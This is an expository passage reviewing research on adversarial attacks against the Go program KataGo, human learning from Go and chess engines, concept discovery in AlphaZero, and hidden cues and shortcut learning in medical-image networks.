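Nearly all of this work uses VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues debugged one version of it and asked workers whether to trust another, and further versions supplied the explanations for the bird lessons of 2019 and 2022. The version that Selvaraju and colleagues tested on ImageNet missed 10.89 percent of pictures with five guesses, compared with 5.1 percent for Karpathy and 12.0 percent for the other annotator, though on different pictures. A network design with an error rate between those of two trained people was thus useful for debugging, trust and teaching within a few years.

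*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* used explanations from a bird classifier both to teach students and to investigate the classifier's mistakes. In one case, the classifier had labelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird. Given a photograph of the correct species, the explanation method copied over the red wing patch, which was barely visible in the original picture. The classifier had probably made the mistake because it lacked the same clue that a student would have needed.

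## Go and chess: the examples of AI stronger than humans

The best Go and chess programs play better than any human, whereas the networks that taught people to name birds only had to be better than their students. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016.

Go programs have improved a lot since then. Go and chess players often measure strength with Elo ratings, where a lead of $D$ points over an opponent corresponds to winning this share of the games:

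$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human Go player has passed a rating of 3,900 points, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, AlphaGo Zero would lose only about one game in 1,600 to a player rated 3,900. If any AI system no longer needed debugging, it would be a program like this.

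### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills an enemy group's last liberty removes that group from the board.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network learned by playing against itself and has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses both to search possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches, and more visits make it stronger.

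In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal Go program assumes that its opponent plays the same way it does. The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network, but they did not use its weights.

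The adversary started from random settings and would have lost every game to a strong opponent. So the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it could beat the newest version playing without search, they gradually let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary the researchers trained won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This was a familiar kind of bug, and the researchers fixed it with a few lines of code that forbade KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

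Repeating the training against the patched program produced a much more serious attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

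Wang and colleagues tested this cyclic attack on KataGo without the patch as well, at several levels of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could easily be 60 or 80 percent. More search clearly helps KataGo, but even an impractical amount did not remove the fault.

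People can carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other strong programs. The adversary did less well against programs it had not trained on, but its win rates of 6.1 percent against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo are still high for such a poor player.

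The adversary really is a poor player. It loses to human amateurs, who do not fall for the ring.

### A circle that no rating can describe

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. If each player's strength were a single number, and the player with the higher number won most games, the adversary's number would have to be both higher and lower than the amateurs', which is impossible.

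Elo ratings make the size of the problem clear. Winning 97.3 percent of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points:

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\left(\frac{0.973}{0.027}\right) \approx 623$$

If the adversary is 623 points above KataGo, it must be even further above amateurs, who are far below KataGo. The formula then predicts that amateurs would win fewer than 3 games in 100 against the adversary, but they win easily. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because the rating gaps around a circle must add up to zero and here every gap has the same sign.

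The system in the earlier example, which was better at naming birds and worse at answering questions, was hard to place on a single scale because the comparison combined two tasks. Even Go, a single task with an exact definition of winning, has no single scale that fits all the players.

A tournament could still produce a ranking by averaging each player's results over a set of opponents, but the ranking would depend on who entered. Suppose that KataGo wins half its games against copies of itself and all its games against amateurs, and that the adversary wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo and none against amateurs. If a share $k$ of the opponents are copies of KataGo, KataGo's average is $1 - 0.5k$ and the adversary's is $0.973k$. The adversary ranks higher when copies of KataGo make up more than about 68 percent of the opponents.

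The adversary does not play Go well, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and this could be a reason not to count it. They treat the circle, in which the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, as evidence that it exploits a particular weakness, since a program that was simply stronger than KataGo would beat amateurs too. Without the adversary, the order of KataGo, professionals and amateurs is consistent and predicts the results of ordinary games very well.

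But this does not show that KataGo is stronger than humans, because humans can play the adversary's strategy. Pelrine beats KataGo when he uses the attack, though nobody beats it on equal terms in ordinary play. Whether KataGo is stronger than a good human player therefore depends on whether that player knows this one attack.

The case also shows that average performance can be a poor guide to worst-case performance. KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it heavily for years before anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploited the weakness. Every Go opponent is trying to find mistakes, so years of strong results in the game ought to be better evidence of reliability than they would be for an image classifier, for example.

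Transparency helped somewhat in investigating the fault. Wang and colleagues compared the activations inside KataGo's network for pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few feature maps differed sharply at layer 26. The same feature maps changed when KataGo's developers later trained the program on ring positions. This was ordinary debugging, applied to a program far stronger than any professional player. It showed roughly where in the network the problem is, but has not led to a repair.

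### Three defences that failed

The attack looked easy to fix, because people can explain it to a beginner in a few minutes and KataGo's developers had as many examples of it as they wanted. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then beat the December 2023 and May 2024 versions with other variants of the cyclic attack.

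They also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, in a position where it needs to capture one stone back immediately. Go forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule prevents the recapture. A group that had seemed dead then comes back to life. KataGo's network had the information it needed to avoid this, because its input marks every move that the rule forbids.

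For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each adversary it had trained against. But the last adversary still won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, and a new adversary that had not trained in any of the earlier rounds won 81 percent at 512 visits. The new adversary had used less than 5 percent as much computing power as the program it beat.

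The third defence replaced the type of network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but a cyclic adversary beat it in 78 percent of games.

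| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
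| Nine-round arms race | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Some results in the table favor defenders. The fresh adversary rarely won when KataGo searched more, and attacks on the defended programs generally needed more training or won less often than the original attack. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing power. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, so a faster way of finding attacks might eventually lead to a robust program.

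The adversaries varied the size of the ring, its place on the board and the stones inside it. A person would see these as the same trick, but each variation was partly new to KataGo. The program seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning what they have in common. Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how a ring can be captured.

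There is little evidence on more recent programs. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap. Before the match, he had said that beating AI in an even game was impossible at present, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes the play in the final game as steady and territorial, and does not mention rings.

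A month later, Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, told viewers of a livestream that the best programs can now lose to people. The Chinese news item *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) describes his method as playing like an idiot, with moves so messy that the program follows along and slowly gets into trouble. Ke said this works even after giving the program nine stones. He played no game to prove it, so his remark is weak evidence about the programs of 2026, but it is consistent with what Pelrine did a few years earlier.

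Shin and Ke could both be right, because Shin was talking about winning by playing well and Ke was talking about winning with a particular kind of bad play.

### What professionals learned from Go programs

The other half of the third stage, machine teaching, has much better support. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 749,190 moves by professional players, made before and after a superhuman program became publicly available, with the choices of such a program. After the release, the professionals' moves got better and closer to the program's suggestions. The improvement was largest early in the game, when the outcome is most uncertain. In a 2023 version of the work (Choi and colleagues), younger players gained more, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI.

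*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), a review of this research, reports that the quality of professional Go players' moves was fairly stable until a free, open-source program came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by just over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. The gain per move is modest, but each player makes well over a hundred moves in a game, and these professionals had already spent their lives on Go.

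In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the alternatives, generating 58 billion hypothetical positions in the process. Players' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves were associated with better decisions, so they seem to have done more than memorise the program's moves.

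Both studies use a program to judge human play. This is reasonable when the program is so much stronger than the players. But if people got better at something the program gets wrong, such as judging whether a ring of stones is safe, the program would mark their better moves as mistakes.

Before-and-after comparisons also leave room for other causes, such as better online training. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied Go players' decisions after AlphaGo, and a natural experiment helps to separate the causes. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new open-source program. According to Bilalić and colleagues, these players did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did. The soldiers had lived through the same years and had almost certainly heard about AlphaGo, so the comparison suggests that the program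 itself caused the improvement. However, military service may also have left the soldiers less time and energy for practice.

Anyone could replay AlphaGo's published games, but a player with a program at home could also enter a position, try a move, and see the program's estimate of each side's chances and the continuation it expected. This difference matters for transparency. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that seeing an AI's actions may not be enough to improve human decisions meaningfully, while seeing its reasoning process does seem to help. This would explain why the improvement that Choi and colleagues measured began in 2017, when people could run a program themselves, rather than with AlphaGo's match in March 2016.

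By 2026, professionals routinely used these lessons in their games. In the second game of Shin Jin-seo's match, KataGo opened with one of the long corner sequences that AI introduced to Go. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a top-grade professional, told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from AI, the match would have been difficult even with a three-stone handicap.

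Elite chess players, by contrast, improved steadily over about four decades, with no sudden jump for the group as a whole, according to Bilalić and colleagues' analysis of 11.6 million decisions. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, although Magnus Carlsen credited one of them, AlphaZero, with making him a very different player. One likely reason is that chess players had already had superhuman engines for about twenty years, whereas Go professionals went from having no superhuman engine to having a free one in about a year.

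Players were also learning chess from computers well before computers were stronger than the best humans. The review by Bilalić and colleagues describes a study of players in the 1980s, when home chess computers were much weaker than grandmasters. West German players, who could buy these computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly could not. The two countries differed in many other ways, but it makes sense that a computer would help players weaker than itself.

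### Whether machine-found ideas spread and last

Beheim examined 118,348 Go games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and found a smaller effect of AI than talk of a revolution would suggest. He concentrated on the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening, and measured how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next. This measure jumped in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The game changed much more in the early 1930s, when young professionals in Japan invented a family of new openings.

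This is compatible with the gains Choi and colleagues found. Players can choose much better moves within familiar types of opening, and much of what AI programs play may agree with what professionals already believed.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled the fights on the board are across whole games. Their software adds a stone at a random point, records how KataGo's forecast of who will own each area changes, and repeats this many times. Two areas whose forecasts tend to change together get a strong link, especially if they are close to each other. Tension, the measure of entanglement, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which grows when many areas depend on each other at once. For example, two areas joined by a link of 0.5 have a tension of 0.5, which rises to 1 if a third area is joined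 to both by links of 0.5.

Professional games from 2016 to 2026 had higher tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and were nearly as entangled as games by the program Leela Zero. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have learned to handle more complicated positions. The cause is somewhat uncertain, because the rise in their data began around 2008, years before AlphaGo. They point out that the first fairly strong Go programs appeared around then. If those programs were responsible, professionals were learning from machines they could still beat. The internet is another possible explanation.

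Higher tension also doesn't indicate better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce the most for much of the game.

An experiment can show what would have happened without AI, which historical records can't. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, had 1,155 people play a simple game in which they made ten moves through a network of linked dots, and each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to miss this strategy because they dislike early losses, but a learning program found it in under five minutes of practice.

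The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines, and all the later players were human. Members of each new generation saw the scores of several earlier players, picked one to learn from and watched how that player moved. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

Nobody found the best strategy in 14 of the 15 populations without machines. In 9 of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, though none of them had seen a machine play. It died out in the other six. The average lead of the populations with machines shrank from roughly 400 points in the first generation of learners to about 230 in the last. Between 30 and 50 percent of people in each generation could describe the strategy in their own words, although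 nobody had explained it to them.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports a less hopeful result from an earlier experiment. An algorithm played second in chains of eight players, each of whom saw only the previous player's solution. The next person did better, but the advantage soon disappeared further down the chain. The algorithm was no better than a person overall; it just took early losses more often. Learners also could not choose whom to copy, whereas in the 2026 experiment 87 percent of people picked the demonstrator with the highest score.

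The two experiments suggest that people keep a machine's discovery if it is clearly better, they can see that it is better, and they can copy it. Go meets all three conditions because each game has a clear winner and the program's moves are visible. Many subjects lack such a clear score. The point game is also far simpler than Go, and its best strategy can be stated in one sentence.

### Teaching chess grandmasters something new

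All of these learners worked out for themselves what to take from the machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) were more ambitious in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games, for ideas that people do not have, and then taught these ideas to grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues write $M$ for all machine knowledge and $H$ for all human knowledge. The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains ideas found in both, such as the value of a queen. $H - M$ is the knowledge unique to humans, and $M - H$ is the knowledge unique to machines. Most work on explaining AI looks for familiar human ideas inside the machine, so it stays in the overlap. Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas from $M - H$ instead.

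Schut and colleagues first looked for candidate ideas in AlphaZero's network. When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers they used. They assume that an idea corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, described by a vector $v$ of the same length. Multiplying each entry of $v$ by the matching number in the list and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present in the position.

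To find such a vector, they used AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it considers worse. Let $g_t$ be the list of numbers after $t$ moves of the good line, and $b_t$ the list after $t$ moves of a poor one. If the good line is good because it carries out some idea, the idea should score at least as high at every step of the good line. Many vectors meet this condition, so the method picks the simplest, meaning the one whose entries have the smallest total size:

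$$\min_v \; |v_1| + |v_2| + \dots + |v_n| \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot g_t \ge v \cdot b_t \;\text{ for every } t$$

Minimising this total pushes most entries to exactly zero, which makes the vector sparse. (A vector of nothing but zeros also meets the condition as written, so in practice the good line has to win by some margin.)

Suppose that each position is described by three numbers, and that the good line has (4, 1, 2) after one move and (5, 0, 2) after two, while the poor line has (2, 1, 3) and then (3, 2, 2). The differences between the good line and the poor one are (2, 0, −1) and (2, −2, 0). If the good line must score at least 1 higher than the poor line at each step, the smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a margin of exactly 1 both times. The method has picked out the first number, which is higher in the good line at both steps. In the real method, several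 poor lines branch off at different points, which rules out more of the vectors that fit only by accident. Schut and colleagues also reversed the condition to find ideas that a good line avoids.

They did this for positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Because both versions were so strong, an idea that distinguishes them is unlikely to be one that beginners learn.

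The researchers next discarded candidates that could not be taught. For each vector, they collected as puzzles positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line met the condition above. They then trained an early version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of these puzzles, on some of them. If the idea was real and useful, this student should improve on the remaining puzzles by more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

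A second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's numbers for thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They extracted a set of basic directions from each collection, then tried to rebuild each candidate vector from a limited number of them. A candidate passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

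This method only estimates novelty. Grandmasters may know ideas that rarely appear in their games, and the method would count these as unknown to humans.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in the experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, usually four puzzles per idea. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles shared an idea.

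| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four improved. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Performance rose on eight of the 13 ideas in the study, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

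In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to attack a black knight, and returns to the natural square only after Black has chased it away with a pawn. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn move it provokes weakens the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them in a quiet position with no immediate reward was new. On puzzles that used this idea, the grandmaster went from none of four correct to two of four.

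Schut and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept, and it included only four people. Nearly half of the overall gain came from the first grandmaster, who started from zero. The other three went from 33 to 49 percent. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from its counts gives at least 0.3. That would make the result less certain, though still unlikely to be pure chance.

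The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After a first round of strange puzzles with strange answers, a strong player might start looking for stranger moves and do better without having learned any particular idea. Schut and colleagues mention this kind of priming, and argue that top players look for unusual moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters, who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, would have helped to show whether priming explained the improvement. The researchers ran this comparison with their AI students, but not with people. They also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured whether the grandmasters came to agree with AlphaZero, not whether they won more games.

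Schut and colleagues left written explanations out of the lesson because these can be wrong, and because existing words may not fit a new idea. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, notes that models can now explain the reasoning behind their moves in English. These explanations could help students a lot, provided they match what actually led to the moves.

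### What only humans know

Schut and colleagues deliberately excluded $H - M$, the knowledge that only humans have, from their search. Their method could hardly have found it, because it looks for ideas as directions inside the machine's network, and an idea the machine lacks has no direction there.

The cyclic attack shows that this set is not empty in Go. Amateurs easily learn that a large ring of stones can be captured, but KataGo's network fails to represent this reliably even after training on many examples. The network also represents a great deal that no professional knows. Neither $M$ nor $H$ therefore contains the other, even in the game that Selvaraju and colleagues chose as an example of AI that is significantly stronger than humans.

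They were right that such a program can teach, and Go now provides stronger evidence of this than they had. But students can also learn the program's mistakes. Professionals use KataGo to review their games, and they are usually right to trust its evaluation over their own. If one of those games contained a large ring of stones that was about to be captured, KataGo could give the player who was about to lose a 99 percent chance of winning. A student would need to know about this fault to disregard the evaluation, and people know about it only because researchers kept debugging a program that was already superhuman.

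## Medical images: networks that see what doctors cannot and miss what doctors see

An eye doctor can find signs of diabetes or glaucoma in a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but cannot tell the patient's sex from it. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) reports that convolutional networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients could identify the patient's sex.

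They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), a standard score in research on medical AI. Suppose someone picks one man's photograph and one woman's at random. The AUC is the probability that the network gives the man's photograph the higher score for "male":

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{man}} > s_{\text{woman}})$$

If the network gives two men scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two women scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the man has the higher score in three of the four man-woman pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network gets 1.

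The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups of new patients. In the larger group, they estimated age to within 3.3 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by about 7 years. The photographs were much less informative on other questions. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and estimates of body mass index were only slightly better than guessing the average. For heart attacks and similar events in the next five years, the AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator.

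To find out what the networks were using, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps for each prediction and asked ophthalmologists, who did not know which prediction each map was for, what the maps highlighted. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. That narrows the search but doesn't show whether the disc's size, shape, colour or edge matters. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks trained just to produce them, so the networks that scored 0.97 may have used something else.

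Other researchers have since confirmed that networks can predict sex from retinal photographs, but with lower scores. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs* (2021) was right on 86.5 percent of photographs from the same collection as its training data, and on 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 on a mixed population of patients. In March 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the predictions as elusive, and compared the problem to Go and chess programs that suggest excellent moves without making clear why.

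### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assume they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. On chest X-rays from a collection the network had not been trained on, the AUC was at least 0.91 for every group. Networks also predicted race from mammograms and chest CT scans, though somewhat less well.

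The researchers then spent most of the paper looking for the cue. They checked whether facts about the patients could predict race without the picture, and whether the network could still predict race from a damaged picture.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 at most |
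| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, evened out | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-ray with the regions marked by saliency maps covered up | at least 0.67 |

None of these tests identified a cue the networks relied on. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They also did well when trained on pictures filtered to leave only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. Saliency maps did not help, because they showed no region that mattered consistently.

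Some evidence suggests that other facts about patients explain part of this ability. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but could not predict race nearly as well. It attributed the success they did have with race to medical differences between the groups. Heart ultrasound is a different kind of image, so the finding does not contradict the X-ray results. But it does suggest caution about the table's first three rows, because an image may contain much more detail about a patient's build and health than a few entries in a medical record.

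Learning to recognise race in X-rays would not make a radiologist better at finding disease, even though the three-stage framing would treat an ability that no radiologist has as an opportunity for machine teaching. The important question is whether networks that diagnose disease use the same information, which is a question for debugging.

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black patients at a hospital had the same lung disease, and doctors found it in 90 of the White patients but only 70 of the Black patients. The hospital's records would then list 30 sick Black patients as healthy. A network trained on these records could learn to report the disease less readily in Black patients, if it can recognise which patients are Black. This fault would make its answers match the records more closely, and so raise its score on a test based on the same records. A radiologist checking the network's answers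 one at a time would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because radiologists cannot tell from the X-rays which patients are Black.

Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research that found networks were more likely to wrongly label Black patients and women as healthy than White patients and men. Their own experiments did not test whether recognising race causes such gaps. They write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce unequal results, which is plausible but goes further than their evidence.

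The recommendations are better supported. Blurring or masking the images is unlikely to remove the information about race without ruining them for diagnosis, so developers should compare a model's errors across racial groups, which requires datasets that record race. This comparison can reveal unfairness even if nobody ever identifies the cue the model uses.

### The letters on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the networks had learned something other than signs of the disease. They trained their own networks in the same way, using DenseNet-121, a design that Gichoya and colleagues also used to predict race.

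The usual training data combined about 400 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, with more than 112,000 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. A network that learned to recognise the source, which researchers call shortcut learning, would appear to diagnose COVID-19 very accurately.

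The network did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on X-rays from the original sources, even though the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

Saliency maps showed some of what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the picture.

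DeGrave and colleagues' second method was to train a pair of networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed the letters.

The researchers next swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first patient and rose by 13.85 for the second. A change of $\Delta$ in the log odds multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta}$, so the odds fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

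This is a better example of debugging with heat maps than the doctor and nurse classifier, because the researchers changed the pictures and confirmed what the maps had suggested. It also fits the finding by Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps could confirm reliance on a visible tag when someone already suspected it. DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect the letters, since they knew how the dataset had been put together. The maps were useless for the race cue, which was spread over the whole picture and had no name.

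Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. If more men than women in the data have COVID-19, a network can improve its score by recognising men, and this can work just as well in a new hospital where the same is true. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from other hospitals. A network that can pick up traits that have little to do with the disease therefore has more ways to get the diagnosis right without relying on signs of the disease.

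A review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models for reading COVID-19 scans, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason. Better data helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for differences in sharpness and contrast that could give away the diagnosis, and found them in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists but not in three curated by medical professionals. *An Exploratory Study* (October 2026), a small test of language models on urology images, warns that these newer models also rely on irrelevant features of pictures.

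### Networks compared with doctors

For several years, networks have diagnosed some diseases about as accurately as doctors, or more accurately. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared a network with nine physicians at recognising acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, in chest X-rays. The network was right 84.7 percent of the time and the physicians 80.8 percent. It missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms.

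The correct answers in that study were the combined judgements of at least six physicians, who also had other information about the patients. The network was therefore better than a typical physician at agreeing with a panel of physicians. The test could not show that the network was better than the panel, because any disagreement counted as the network's mistake.

In a larger study from 2024, *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, a network covering 26 diagnoses outperformed radiologists and other physicians on chest X-rays. Its lead was especially clear on images from different X-ray machines, where the COVID-19 networks might have been expected to fail. Networks can evidently cope with new equipment if their training prepares them for it.

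Even within one type of image, the chest X-ray, networks were far better than doctors at recognising race, modestly better at recognising a severe form of lung failure, and unreliable at recognising COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues did not compare their COVID-19 networks with radiologists, but no radiologist would change a diagnosis because of the lettering on an X-ray.

Skin cancer research has a similar history. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, concludes that the early studies established networks could match dermatologists under experimental conditions. Those studies left open how well networks do on kinds of lesion missing from their training, and whether using them reduces missed cancers or unnecessary operations.

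*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that named the right type of lesion in about 80 percent of the pictures in a standard public test, better than most of the doctors who had taken the same test. It was right only about 54 percent of the time on photographs that patients had taken themselves, some of which showed kinds of lesion that were not in its training data.

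### Whether explanations protect clinicians
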